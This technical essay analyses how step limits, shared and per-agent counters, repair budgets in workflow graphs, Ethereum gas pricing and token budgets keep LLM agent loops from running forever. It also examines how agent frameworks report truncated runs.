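A loop in λ_A ends however often its body calls `again`, because fix₂₀ is shorthand for 20 nested copies of the body, and the underlying calculus has no infinite runs. This argument requires that the language's memory hold only data. A function stored in memory could look itself up and call itself forever without using fixₙ.

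Liu's theorem is true if "within *n* unfoldings" means that unfoldings are never nested more than *n* deep. But the cost bound is then false, because an operator pays for every call, not just those in the deepest chain. If a body makes up to *m* paid calls and calls `again` up to *b* times, the maximum number of paid calls is *m*(*b*ⁿ − 1)/(*b* − 1) when *b* is at least 2, and *mn* when *b* is 1.

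The corollary for ordinary agents still holds despite this problem, because in Liu's translation of a tool-using agent each possible reply leads to at most one further pass, which satisfies the condition. A language could also enforce the condition with an *affine* type system, which rejects programs that use a given value more than once. An affine rule for `again` would make the printed theorem true for every body the type checker accepts.

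Liu also developed the theory in the proof assistant Coq. Liu describes this work as full in one version of the abstract, with 1,519 lines, 42 theorems and no proofs left out, and as "partial" in another, with 1,567 lines and 43 completed proofs. Liu lists the termination of bounded loops among the checked results. Coq cannot prove a statement that has a counterexample unless its axioms contradict each other. If the Coq version of the language allows the body above, the checked theorem must therefore differ from the printed one, perhaps by limiting depth. The Coq version also assumes as an axiom that every model call and tool call returns, which Liu acknowledges may be false for real services.

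Liu's experiments couldn't have exposed the problem either. They compared the cost bound with five loops, including two that computed factorials and a research agent that made 15 of its 40 permitted calls. None exceeded its bound, but a loop that continues once per pass never would.

### Limits on depth and limits on the total

An agent that delegates work can easily have the same structure as the body that continues twice. Suppose an agent with *k* steps left uses one, hands part of the task to a sub-agent with a limit of *k* − 1, waits for the result and then carries on with *k* − 1 steps of its own. The inner `again` corresponds to the sub-agent, and the outer `again` to the rest of the parent's run. If every agent delegates at every step, a limit of 20 allows 1,048,575 model calls.

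The number *n* in λ_A limits depth. Each sub-call gets its own copy of the remaining steps, and steps taken in one copy don't reduce the others. A limit on the total uses a single counter that all the agents share. With a shared counter of 20, the parent and all its sub-agents together make at most 20 model calls.

Many systems start each sub-agent with a fresh counter. If a parent with 20 steps can launch one sub-agent per step, and each sub-agent also has 20, they can make 20 + 400 = 420 model calls, for $4.20. If those sub-agents can launch one more level of sub-agents, the maximum is 8,420 calls, or $84.20. These figures assume a fixed number of levels. If any agent can launch another of the same kind with a fresh counter, the run may never end, because each agent can launch a new one on its first step and wait for it, using only one of its 20 steps.

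A depth limit prevents this endless chain and is easy to implement because each agent only needs to know its own depth. A shared counter is the simplest way to limit the total number of steps as well. When all the agents run in one process, the counter can be a single variable that the scaffold lowers before each model call. Agents running in parallel on several machines need either a common service that hands out steps or a budget divided in advance. For example, a parent that has used one of its 20 steps could give 10 to one sub-agent and 9 to another, then stop. The total is still 20, and the agents don't need to communicate while they work. But if the first sub-agent finishes in two steps, no other agent can use the remaining eight unless it hands them back.

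Liu's cost formula can cover delegation if the amount counted for calling a sub-agent includes everything the sub-agent might use. To set that amount, the operator first needs a reliable maximum for the sub-agent and any agents below it.

### What the caller receives at zero

Liu gives two accounts of what happens when a loop's limit reaches zero. In one, the result is undefined, and in the other, the evaluation rule, the loop returns the current value. The evaluation rule fits better with the language's type-safety theorem, under which a well-typed program either returns a value of the right type or fails a check the programmer wrote.

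The two accounts lead to different behaviour. Suppose the agent working on the README file has a limit of 1. The model outputs a request to print the file, the body passes the text to `again`, and the limit is now zero. Under the evaluation rule, the agent returns the contents of the README as its result. With a limit of 2, the agent writes the diagram into the file and returns whatever the writing tool printed, so the work is done but the user never gets the message about it. Both results are text, as a real answer would be, so the program that called the agent can't tell from the type that the limit cut the run short.

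This matters most when another program uses the result. A person who asks for a summary and gets a raw web page will notice, but a pipeline may pass the page to a second agent as "the findings of the research agent" without any check.

If the result is undefined, an implementation has to replace it with a definite outcome, such as an exception. The caller then knows that the limit ended the run, but loses the current value unless the exception includes it.

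λ_A already has what it needs to return both the value and the reason for stopping. The current value can be a pair made up of a flag and some text. The flag starts as false, and the body sets it to true only when the model replies without requesting a tool. If the limit runs out first, the zero rule returns the pair with the flag still false. A true flag shows that the model ended the run.

### Limits in 835 configuration files

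Many developers describe agents in configuration files that list a model, a prompt, some tools and perhaps a step limit, and leave the loop to a framework. Few write agents in a language like λ_A. Liu built a program that translates such configuration files into λ_A. Liu also built a *lint* tool, which checks a file for defects without running the agent.

Liu collected 2,225 files from GitHub and ran the tool on the 835 that were valid agent configurations. The tool reported at least one error in 786 of them, or 94.1%. This rate doesn't measure how many agents were broken, because more than half of the 835 files were for CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools in Python code, so those files are incomplete by design. The tool also reported errors in about 88% of the other 394 files, mostly because of empty prompts, but some of those agents get their prompts from code.

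The findings about stopping changed substantially as Liu refined the checker. An early version reported 483 files that gave the model no tool for ending the run. In 300 of these, the framework could detect in another way that the agent had finished. Another 95 set a maximum number of iterations, which Liu treats as a warning because the run can end only by being cut off. That left 88 files, about a tenth of the 835, with neither an exit nor a limit. The 94.1% figure still counts all 483 as errors.

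Liu then checked 50 of the reported errors by hand, all from frameworks other than CrewAI. In 27 cases the setting was missing, and in 23 the accompanying code supplied it, so the tool's precision was 54%. An extended version that also analyzed the Python code ruled out 22 of the 23 false alarms, raising precision to 96%. On a larger sample of 175, it left no false alarms. For the CrewAI files in that sample, however, Liu judged correctness from general knowledge of the framework instead of reading each project. Liu also planted 42 faults in working configurations, and the tool found all of them.

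The evidence about step limits is weaker. Of the 50 sampled errors checked by hand, 14 concerned step limits, and 10 of those were real. But Liu's overall results list only one step-limit error in all 835 files, so the two counts conflict. Liu may have used different versions of the tool for them. Also, a missing step limit in a configuration file often means only that the framework's default applies.

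### What frameworks count, and what they do at the limit

The frameworks' defaults are hard to compare because they count different things. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, `max_turns` limits the number of passes through the loop. Each pass includes one model call and any tools it requests. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party description of version 0.6.0, lists a default of 10. OpenAI also uses "turn" in a broader sense, as it does in Codex, and *Running agents* on its developer site counts a whole SDK run as one turn.

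LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are pieces of work. Its `recursion_limit` setting limits the total number of steps in a run, not the depth of recursion. According to a tutorial by Machine Learning Plus, each execution of a node counts as one step and the default limit is 25, though this may have changed in newer versions. If one node calls the model and another runs the tools, each full pass uses two steps, so a limit of 25 allows 13 model calls. That is fewer than an agent in CrewAI gets from its default of 20 iterations, if each iteration makes one call.

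A limit on model calls may only loosely limit the number of tool calls. TanStack's *maxIterations* page, which documents a similar setting in a TypeScript library, warns that one iteration can produce many parallel tool calls and recommends a separate check for developers who want to limit them. If a tool call takes ten tokens to write, a 1,000-token reply can contain 100 of them, so ten iterations could start 1,000 tool calls. When the tools are sub-agents, each call can start another loop.

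In the OpenAI library, one agent can pass control to another, which is called a handoff. OpenAI's SDK guide, *Running agents*, shows that a handoff changes the current agent and continues the same loop, so all the agents in the chain share one limit. But `max_turns` applies only to a single run. If a tool's code starts a second run, that run has its own limit, and the total can exceed 10 turns.

When an agent reaches its step limit, frameworks either raise an error or return something that looks like a result. LangGraph raises an error, which LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes as a way to prevent infinite loops. The error doesn't show that the agent was in an infinite loop, because complex graphs may reach the default limit naturally. For those cases, LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* recommends passing in a higher limit. Developers therefore have to work out whether the agent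 was stuck or just needed more steps.

The OpenAI library raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception. This makes the truncation obvious, but the work done so far can be hard to recover. In a thread on the company's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reports getting the exception with neither a final answer nor the last tool result, although some of the work seemed complete. Catching the exception and trying one more round only produced it again.

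OpenAI now lets developers supply a handler that returns a chosen output instead of raising the exception. The example in its guide returns a message that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit, with a suggestion to narrow the request. A person will understand this, but a program that reads only the final output gets text whether or not the agent finished. The developer can let the program distinguish the two cases by having the handler return a value that no successful run can produce.

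Older versions of LangChain had the same weakness. LangChain's *Max Iterations* uses a prompt designed to make the model keep requesting a tool called Jester, which doesn't exist. With a limit of two iterations, the agent by default returned the fixed sentence "Agent stopped due to max iterations." A program could check for that sentence, but a model that may output anything could also write it as an ordinary answer. The alternative setting called the model once more to generate an answer. In the example, that answer was "Jester is the tool to use for this question", which reads like a conclusion even though both attempts to use the tool had failed.

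The loop still terminates if a final model call is added, as long as the scaffold returns whatever the model outputs. It then makes at most *n* + 1 model calls. If the scaffold instead rejects a bad final answer and calls the model again, the retries form a new loop that needs its own limit.

CrewAI describes its limit as the number of iterations before the agent "must provide its best answer". This is better than an error for some tasks, such as research questions, where a partial answer may still be useful. For tasks with a definite end, such as processing every item in a list, it can hide that the agent did only part of the work. In *Agent stops in the middle and never goes to the end*, a thread on CrewAI's forum, a user describes an agent that kept stopping partway through a list of web addresses. The user first suspected the limit on the length of the model's output, but the runs stayed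 below it. Another member suggested raising the iteration limit from its default of 20. The thread doesn't confirm that this limit was the cause, and the user couldn't tell from the agent's output.

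## A workflow graph in which later steps can send work back

A developer can split a long task into several smaller agent loops, each with its own limit, and use ordinary code to choose which one runs next. For example, a small firm might use three loops to turn its invoices into accounts. Extract reads the amounts off the invoices, Sort puts them into categories, and Balance adds them up to get a total that must match the bank statement. These loops are the *nodes* of a graph, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second starts only after the first finishes.

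If no node runs again after it finishes, the graph stops as long as each node does. Termination is harder to prove when a later node can send work back to an earlier one, as when Balance finds that Extract missed an invoice.

### When finished nodes stay finished

Wei proposed Graph Harness in April 2026 as a design for such graphs, without an implementation or experiments. Before any work starts, a planner, which may be a language model, writes a plan as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path along its arrows leads from a node back to itself. The scaffold never changes the graph while that version of the plan is in use. Each node *v* has a timeout τᵥ and a retry budget *b*ᵥ, so it gets at most *b*ᵥ + 1 attempts. A node that ends as executed, failed, cancelled or skipped keeps that status permanently.

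The total running time is therefore at most the sum of τᵥ(*b*ᵥ + 1) over all nodes, plus any time spent waiting for human approval, which has its own timeout. If Extract, Sort and Balance get at most 3, 2 and 4 attempts of ten minutes each, the run takes at most 90 minutes. The model's replies can't change this limit, because the scaffold counts the attempts and stops any that reach their time limit.

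Wei's proof sketch has a mistake that doesn't affect the sum. It counts one change of status for each of a node's six unfinished statuses, which ignores retries. A node that fails ten times and then succeeds changes status 43 times. There is a more serious gap in how human approval is handled. In the printed table of status changes, an approved node returns to ready, runs again and may again need approval, without using up a retry. Unless the scaffold records the approval, the node could repeat this cycle for as long as a person keeps approving it.

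The theorem also covers only one version of the plan. If retries and a changed configuration both fail, the scaffold can ask the planner for a new plan. Wei's rules determine when it may do this, but they don't limit the number of plans. The plan includes each node's retry policy, so a model that writes the plan may also be setting its own limits. If the model may output anything, the scaffold therefore needs to cap both the number of plans and the total attempts in each. For example, a run with at most 5 plans of at most 9 attempts each makes at most 45 attempts.

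Wei deliberately left out any way to reopen a finished node, which makes some kinds of recovery impossible. In Wei's survey of agent projects, three of the four built around graphs showed unproductive loops of failure and recovery, compared with none of the seven built around state machines. Wei warns that these judgements were subjective, and the numbers are small, but a graph that can send work back could plausibly keep doing so.

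### Reopening a finished node

Bhardwaj and colleagues added the missing feature in September 2026. In their engine, each node contains a worker, usually an agent, and a gate, a separate check that accepts or rejects the worker's result. An *attempt* is one run of the worker followed by one run of the gate. The node succeeds when the gate accepts a result, and fails if it runs out of attempts first.

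If Extract missed an invoice, Balance will fail all four of its attempts, and more attempts won't help. A *repair* reopens Extract and every node that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and restores their attempts, since Balance would otherwise have none left. A failed node can send work back only to an ancestor, meaning a node it depends on directly or indirectly. The scaffold starts a repair only when no other node can run, and it allows at most *R* repairs in the whole run.

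The graph stays acyclic because the repair links are not arrows in it. The scaffold makes one pass over the graph, and each repair starts another pass over part of it.

Restoring attempts breaks the simple proof that the run ends. The total number of attempts left is no longer a ranking function, because a repair can raise it from 2 to 9. The number of repairs left doesn't work either, because it stays the same throughout a pass. Their sum also fails, because a repair lowers the number of repairs left by 1 and may raise the number of attempts left by 7.

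Bhardwaj and colleagues instead rank the two numbers as a pair (*r*, *a*), where *r* is the number of repairs left and *a* is the total number of attempts left. The pairs are in lexicographic order, like words in a dictionary, so (*r*′, *a*′) is below (*r*, *a*) if *r*′ < *r*, or if *r*′ = *r* and *a*′ < *a*.

Every attempt lowers *a* by one and leaves *r* unchanged, so the pair falls. Every repair lowers *r* by one, so the pair falls however much *a* rises. The pair cannot fall forever, because *r* never rises and can change at most *R* times. After the last change to *r*, every further step would have to lower *a*, and a natural number can fall only finitely many times.

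The scaffold also does bookkeeping that leaves the pair unchanged, such as marking a node as ready. Each node becomes ready at most once per pass, so the bookkeeping can't go on forever. We can add the number of nodes still waiting as a third component to get a ranking function that covers these steps too.

The same argument gives a maximum number of attempts. With *R* repairs there are at most *R* + 1 passes, and in each pass node *v* makes at most *m*ᵥ attempts, where *m*ᵥ is its limit. The whole run therefore makes at most

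(*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

attempts. With limits of 3, 2 and 4 and two repairs, this is 3 × 9 = 27. The operator can calculate it before starting the run, because the configuration file contains every number in the formula.

### The pair across one repair

In the following run, Extract misses an invoice on the first pass and finds it on the second. The last column is explained below.

| Event | Repairs left (*r*) | Attempts left (*a*) | 10*r* + *a* |
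|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 2 | 9 | 29 |
| Extract passes on its first attempt | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Sort passes on its second attempt | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Balance fails four times | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| A repair reopens all three nodes | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| Extract passes on its second attempt | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Sort passes on its first attempt | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Balance passes on its first attempt | 1 | 5 | 15 |

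The run takes 11 attempts. The repair raises the attempts left from 2 to 9, but the pair still falls from (2, 2) to (1, 9).

A single number is enough for the proof if it gives repairs enough weight, although Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that two variables are needed. In this example, 10*r* + *a* falls at every step, because a repair lowers 10*r* by 10 and raises *a* by at most 9. For other graphs, the weight should be one more than the sum of the attempt limits. The number starts at 29, which is the maximum of 27 attempts plus the two repairs. The two variables are easier to check against the code, but the single number gives the maximum number of attempts and repairs the run could still make.

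A run can reach 27 attempts if, in every pass, Extract and Sort each succeed only on their last permitted attempt and Balance fails every time, sending the work back to Extract. If Balance can send work back only to Sort, each repair reopens just Sort and Balance, so the maximum is 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the looser formula because an operator can use it without working out which nodes a repair reopens. They mention a tighter formula that uses the sum over the largest reopened part of the graph, which is 6 here. That sum can replace the 9 only in passes after a repair, because using it for all three passes would give 18, which a run can exceed.

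An attempt can include many model calls. If each worker is an agent with a budget of 100 steps, 27 attempts allow 2,700 model calls. The theorem also assumes that every run of a worker or gate ends. The engine enforces this for workers by limiting elapsed time. The theorem does not cover runs that are waiting for a person's approval, whereas Graph Harness cancels a node if the person takes too long.

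### One repair counter or several

Bhardwaj and colleagues say the whole run must share one repair counter. If each node had its own, they argue, two nodes could repair each other forever while both counters still showed repairs left.

This can't happen if the counters only go down. Suppose Sort and Balance each have their own counter, which starts at two repairs. Every repair lowers one of the counters, so there are at most four repairs and five passes, and the run makes at most 5 × 9 = 45 attempts. The proof is the same as before, except that *r* is now the sum of the counters.

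The paper illustrates the claim with a diagram in which node P repairs node Q and Q repairs P, but its own definition of a repair rules this out. Each node would have to be an ancestor of the other, so the graph would contain a cycle and the engine would reject it. This doesn't affect the termination theorem, because the theorem is about a shared counter.

Separate counters can allow an endless run if repairs restore them. A repair already restores the attempts of every node it reopens, and a programmer who stores the repair counter in the same record could easily restore that too. A single node is then enough to cause an endless run. When Balance sends work back to one of its ancestors, the scaffold also reopens Balance, which immediately gets back the repair it just used.

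Leaving the failed node's own counter alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we add a node called Tax, which fills in a tax return from Extract's output. Balance and Tax each have one repair, and neither depends on the other. The firm has a disputed invoice that the bank statement includes but the tax rules exclude.

1. Extract leaves the invoice out, so Balance fails and sends the work back. Balance now has no repairs left, and Tax has one.
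2. Extract includes the invoice, so Balance passes but Tax fails and sends the work back. Tax now has no repairs left, but the scaffold has restored Balance's counter to one.
3. Extract leaves the invoice out again, so Balance fails again, which restores Tax's counter.

This can continue forever, although neither node requests a repair when its counter is zero. With a shared counter of two, the run would have to stop after the third pass.

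Repairs can safely restore another node's counter if the restoring goes only one way. Suppose a repair by Tax restores Balance's counter, but a repair by Balance doesn't restore Tax's. The run must still end, because every step lowers its rank when we compare Tax's repairs left first, then Balance's repairs left, then attempts left. Restoring Balance's counter does raise the maximum number of passes, from five to nine if each node has two repairs.

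A shared repair counter is the better default because it keeps the maximum number of passes low. Ten nodes with two repairs each allow 21 passes, while a shared limit of two repairs allows three. Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine will not run a graph that allows repairs without setting such a limit, or one whose nodes specify different values for it.

### What is decidable for nets with resets

Bhardwaj and colleagues connect restored attempts to a known difficulty with Petri nets, a standard mathematical model of workflows. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. A *reset arc* removes all the tokens from a place. If a place holds one token for each attempt a node has used, a repair empties that place, as a reset arc would.

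A program can always decide whether a Petri net with resets terminates. But *ω-Petri nets* (2013) notes that the problem is Ackermann-hard, which means that the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. It also lists as undecidable whether such a net can reach a particular configuration and whether its number of tokens stays within some limit. Their review of the literature is more accurate about termination than their introduction, which suggests that the general question is undecidable and that the best anyone can do is find sufficient conditions.

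*Soundness* roughly means that a workflow can always still finish properly. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) concludes that every existing version of soundness is also undecidable once a workflow net has resets. In *Acyclic Petri and Workflow Nets with Resets*, Chistikov, Czerwiński and Hofman (2023) found that if the ordinary arcs of a workflow net form no cycle, a program can decide which configurations the net can reach, even if the resets go backwards. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can still take very long, but the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the net. Such a net resembles an acyclic graph with repairs, except that a repair also puts work back into earlier nodes, while a reset arc can only remove tokens.

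Deciding whether a graph with fixed attempt limits terminates is much easier than these results suggest. Petri nets are hard to analyse because a place can hold any number of tokens, but in the invoice example the three attempt counters have only 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations of values, and each node has only a few statuses. Without a limit on repairs, a program could list every configuration of the scheduler and look for a cycle.

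If the model may output anything, a workflow graph can loop forever whenever a node that can run and fail has a repair link. The earlier nodes pass, the later node fails, the repair restores everything, and the same sequence can happen again. An operator therefore doesn't need a decision procedure to see that such a graph needs a limit on repairs.

### Counters that survive a restart

Like a step counter, a repair counter held in memory resets when the scaffold restarts, so Bhardwaj and colleagues record each repair in a log on disk. Before starting a repair, the scaffold counts the entries already in the log. It then adds an entry for the new repair before reopening any node, so a crash can't leave a node reopened by an unlogged repair. The log is not among the files the agent is allowed to change.

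The proof and its bounds rely on three parts of the code. When the authors wrote this procedure down, they found that only one of those parts had a test. They wrote the missing tests, then deleted each part in turn to see whether its test would fail. When they deleted the code that reads the repair count from the log, the test never finished, because the run kept making repairs.

A test that never finishes is hard to tell apart from a slow one, so the paper recommends setting a deadline and recording expiry as a separate result. The formula also allows a more direct test, which in the invoice example can fail as soon as the 28th attempt starts, without waiting to see whether the run ends.

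Attempts need the same protection as repairs. In the printed procedure, a node's attempt counter starts at zero whenever the scaffold enters the node, so a scaffold that resumes halfway through a node must also count the attempts already in the log. This count can still miss an interrupted attempt, because the procedure records an attempt only after the worker and the gate both finish.

If the agent runs a command that uses up all the memory and crashes the scaffold, that attempt leaves no entry in the log. If another program restarts the scaffold after every crash, the agent can repeat the command forever with no attempts logged. Writing an entry before each attempt would prevent this, as would a limit on restarts stored somewhere the agent can't change.

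### Predicted and observed attempts

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether their engine keeps to its attempt limits, using a single node without repairs and a limit of ten attempts. The worker was a script, not a language model, and fixed one faulty record per attempt. In all nine runs, with between 1 and 16 faulty records, the node made one attempt per record up to the limit, as expected. With 12 and 16 records, it stopped after ten attempts with the work unfinished.

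The engine also stops a node early if a set number of attempts in a row change nothing. In tests with this number set to three, workers made progress on the first 0, 1, 2 or 4 attempts and then stalled. The node stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts respectively, as predicted.

The paper states its early-stopping rule in two inconsistent ways. In the formal version, a node stops three attempts after the last one that changed something, while another passage adds three to the number of attempts that changed something. These runs couldn't show which is correct because the attempts that changed something always came first, and in that case both versions give the same result. If a worker makes changes only on attempts 2 and 4, the node stops after attempt 7, which matches the formal version. The other version gives 5.

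Both experiments show that the counters in one node work. They don't test repairs, so the factor of *R* + 1 rests on the proof and the tests of the code. Even simple counters were worth checking, because early stopping had once been broken for every worker that ran as a separate process. The code compared the files with a snapshot from before the first attempt, so once an attempt had changed a file, every later attempt appeared to make progress. The limit on attempts still applied, so the bug could waste attempts but couldn't make a run endless.

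The limit also held when the agent did nothing. During the paper's preparation, one loop used all four of its attempts every time and then stopped, as the theorem guarantees. The engine had withheld an environment variable that the agent program needed to load its configuration, so the program exited without doing any work and returned empty output. The log recorded four failed attempts but did not show that the agent had never started on the task.

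A similar problem nearly led to the publication of a false result about another company's product. In a comparison of four agent programs, one failed every task after exactly four attempts, while the others succeeded on their first. The test setup had denied the failing program permission to write files. The program also treated its own scratch directory as its workspace, so files it reported as "Created and verified" were not where the gate checked for them.

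Repairs would increase the computation wasted on this kind of fault. If the agent in Balance returned nothing, the scaffold would send the work back to Extract twice, and Extract and Sort would each redo work that was already correct.

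## Fuel counters in Ethereum and in token-budgeted agents

A step budget counts every step as one unit, whether the step costs a tenth of a cent or ten dollars. A fuel counter instead deducts what each operation uses, so it can limit the cost of a run as well as end it.

Programmers use fuel to run programs that nobody has proved to halt. Proof assistants such as Coq and Lean normally accept a function only if it provably terminates. This is a problem for an interpreter of a language with loops, because the interpreted program might run forever. The usual solution is to give the interpreter an extra natural-number argument, called fuel, which falls by one on each recursive call. At zero, the interpreter returns a special "out of fuel" result. The interpreter then terminates on every program, and it is still possible to prove that a particular program returns a certain value given enough fuel.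 An "out of fuel" result does not show that the program runs forever, since it might have finished with one more unit.

### Gas

The best-known fuel counter is in Ethereum, a network of computers (nodes) that keep a shared record of accounts and run small programs stored in it, called contracts. Anyone can add a contract, and the nodes have to run it to check its results. Without a fuel counter, a contract with an endless loop would hang the whole network, and the nodes have no general way to determine whether any given contract contains one.

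Ethereum gives every instruction a price in a unit called gas. Adding two numbers, for example, costs 3 gas. A transaction is a request to move money or run a contract. Its sender sets a gas limit and pays for the whole limit in advance. The node subtracts the price of each instruction before carrying it out. If the gas runs out, the node aborts the transaction and reverses all its changes, but the sender still loses the fee. If the transaction finishes with gas left over, the sender gets the unused part back. A contract that calls another gives it part of its own gas, so all the calls share one limit.

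The remaining gas is a ranking function, because the only instructions that use no gas are ones that end a call. The termination proof holds for any contract, including one written by an attacker.

Agents can use a fuel counter as Ethereum does, but they usually can't undo their actions when the fuel runs out. An Ethereum node can undo a transaction because all its effects are in the record that the nodes keep. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through moving a folder of files leaves half of them in the old place, and nothing can recall an email it has sent.

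### The attacks of 2016

On 22 September 2016, an attacker began sending transactions that repeatedly called EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another contract's code. It cost only 20 gas, but a node often had to read from disk to execute it. Nodes process transactions in batches called blocks, and Wilcke (2016), in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*, counted roughly 50,000 of these calls per block. Some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check, according to Buterin (2016), in *Transaction spam attack*, and the network produced new blocks at a half to a third of its usual rate.

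Every one of these transactions ended within its gas limit, so the termination guarantee held throughout. But Ethereum's designers also relied on gas to limit running time, and for that the prices have to be right. Suppose instruction *i* costs *g*ᵢ gas and takes *t*ᵢ seconds. A transaction with *G* gas can then run for up to

*G* × (the largest value of *t*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ)

seconds. A single underpriced instruction determines this maximum, however accurate the other prices are.

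The quickest remedy was to lower *G*. Buterin advised the operators who assemble blocks to cut the gas limit per block to 1.5 million, about a third of what it had been, and to keep more data in memory. The attacks continued, and three weeks later *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* (Swende, 2016) recommended a temporary limit of 500,000. A lower limit slows attackers, but it also leaves less room for everyone else's transactions.

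The longer-term remedy was to charge more gas. In October, an upgrade called EIP-150 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 150) raised the charge for EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700 gas. At that rate, 50,000 calls would have needed 35 million gas, several times the limit for a block.

The attacks had also filled the shared record with empty accounts, which nodes had to keep storing after the transactions that created them ended. Ethereum needed a second upgrade to remove the accounts.

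### Prices that go out of date

The new gas charges were still too low. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) describes a 2019 test of a short loop that looked up random accounts, with a limit of 10 million gas. The loop ran for 38 to 50 seconds when each lookup used 700 gas, and for 70 to 90 seconds with a similar instruction that used 400. If the rest of the loop uses 16 gas per pass, 10 million gas allows about 14,000 lookups at 700 gas each, or 24,000 at 400. Both results imply roughly three milliseconds per lookup. Additions using the same total amount of gas would take well under a second.

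Lookups also get slower as Ethereum's record grows, so a price that was right one year can be too low a few years later. Ethereum has raised its prices repeatedly:

| Change | In force from | Calling a contract | Reading a stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 2015 | 40 | 50 |
| EIP-150 | October 2016 | 700 | 200 |
| EIP-1884 | December 2019 | 700 | 800 |
| EIP-2929 | April 2021 | 2,600, then 100 | 2,100, then 100 |
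| EIP-8038 | Not yet in force | 3,000, then 100 | 2,100, then 100 |

Since EIP-2929, a transaction pays the high gas charge the first time it uses an account or stored value and 100 gas for each later use, because the node then has the data in memory. Buterin and Swende (2020), in *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes*, cite a test in which the change raised average gas costs by only about 2.4%. Swende and Szilagyi report a benchmark in which the processing time an attacker could force with 25 million gas fell from 14.3 seconds to about 3.1 seconds.

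Before EIP-2929, Ethereum's developers considered an extra charge for lookups that find nothing. They abandoned the idea because a node can determine whether the charge applies only after doing the lookup. If too little gas is left to cover the charge, the node has done work that nobody pays for. An attacker could exploit this by putting each lookup in a nested call with too little gas, letting that call fail and starting another. Under EIP-2929, the node can calculate the price before it does the lookup.

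Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025), in *EIP-8038*, base the next set of prices on measured running times. They time each instruction in several versions of the node software and set its price from the slowest result, at a rate of 75 million gas per second. They also correct an old error in the price of EXTCODESIZE, the instruction used in 2016, which reads the database twice but is still charged for only one read. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reports that the new prices are due to reach Hoodi, a test network, on 15 December 2026.

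### The limits now in force

Ethereum limits both the gas in a block and the gas in a single transaction. The operators who propose blocks can raise or lower the block limit, which was 60 million gas at the end of 2025. Until that December, one transaction could use a whole block's gas. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) now caps each transaction at 16,777,216 gas (2²⁴), and nodes reject any transaction whose sender requests more. If every instruction ran at 75 million gas per second or faster, a transaction at the cap would take at most about 0.22 seconds.

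*Capping Transaction Gas* examined 252 million transactions from a six-month period and found that the gas cap in *EIP-7825* would mainly affect a few sophisticated users, none of whom would have paid more than 0.27 ether extra over that period.

One price per instruction also can't be right for every resource. Buterin (2024) points out in *EIP-7667* that Ethereum priced hash functions (which turn data into short fingerprints) by their running time on ordinary processors. Some newer systems also generate a mathematical proof that a block's results are correct, and hash functions take far longer to prove than their price suggests. The planned upgrade addresses a similar problem with storage by charging a separate kind of gas for permanent additions to the record. Agent developers face the same choice between one counter and several.

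### Two budgets for a search agent

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions requiring several facts, such as the capacity of the arena where a certain hockey team played. One counter limits the agent's tool calls, and another limits the tokens the model writes. The loop stops when the budget runs out, if not before.

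They prove that it stops after at most

(*B*_tool + *B*_tok)/*ζ*

steps, rounded up, where *B*_tool and *B*_tok are the two starting budgets and *ζ* is a fixed minimum charge. The proof assumes that neither counter ever rises and that at least one of them falls by *ζ* or more on every step that continues the loop. Their sum then also falls by at least *ζ* per step.

The fixed minimum charge is essential when charges can be fractions. An agent with $1 that spends 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5 and so on never runs out. Tool calls and tokens are whole numbers, so for them the minimum only rules out free steps. A developer can easily introduce a free step by accident, for example by having the scaffold call the model again after a reply it can't parse, without charging for that reply. A model that may output anything could then send unparseable replies forever.

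With 10 tool calls, 20,000 tokens and a minimum charge of 1, the formula allows 20,010 steps. The bound is correct but far too loose to be useful, because it adds calls to tokens as if they were the same unit. Fang and colleagues describe the sum as mere bookkeeping.

An operator can get a much better bound from the token counter alone. If every step uses at least 200 tokens, the agent can take at most 20,000/200 = 100 steps. If every step also makes a tool call, the limit is 10 steps. If every step uses at least one tool call or at least 200 tokens, but not necessarily both, the limit is 10 + 100 = 110 steps. In general, the operator divides each budget by its own minimum deduction, then adds the results.

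The scaffold has to impose the 200-token minimum charge, because under the arbitrary-output assumption the next reply may be a single token, even if every earlier reply was longer than 200 tokens. The scaffold can do this by charging 200 tokens for any shorter reply.

Fang and colleagues also measured how the agent performed at four budget levels. With one tool call and 100 tokens, the agent running on the model Qwen3-32B gave exactly the right answer to 9% to 15% of questions, depending on the benchmark. With three tool calls and 500 tokens, it got 40% to 64% right, although the termination proof applies equally to both budgets.

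### The cost of rereading the history

The token budget in this agent counts only the model's output tokens. In a long run, input tokens usually far outnumber them because the scaffold sends the whole history with every call.

Suppose the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first step, and each step adds another 2,000 to the history. On step *k* the model reads 2,000*k* tokens, so over *n* steps it reads

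2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000*n*(*n* + 1)

tokens. This is 420,000 tokens for 20 steps and 1,640,000 for 40. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the operator pays $1.26 for reading in the shorter run and $4.92 in the longer one. Doubling the step limit nearly quadruples the cost.

Liu's bound, the number of steps times the token count of the largest call, still holds here but is loose. The last of the 20 steps is the largest, at 40,000 tokens, so the bound is 800,000 tokens, nearly twice the actual total.

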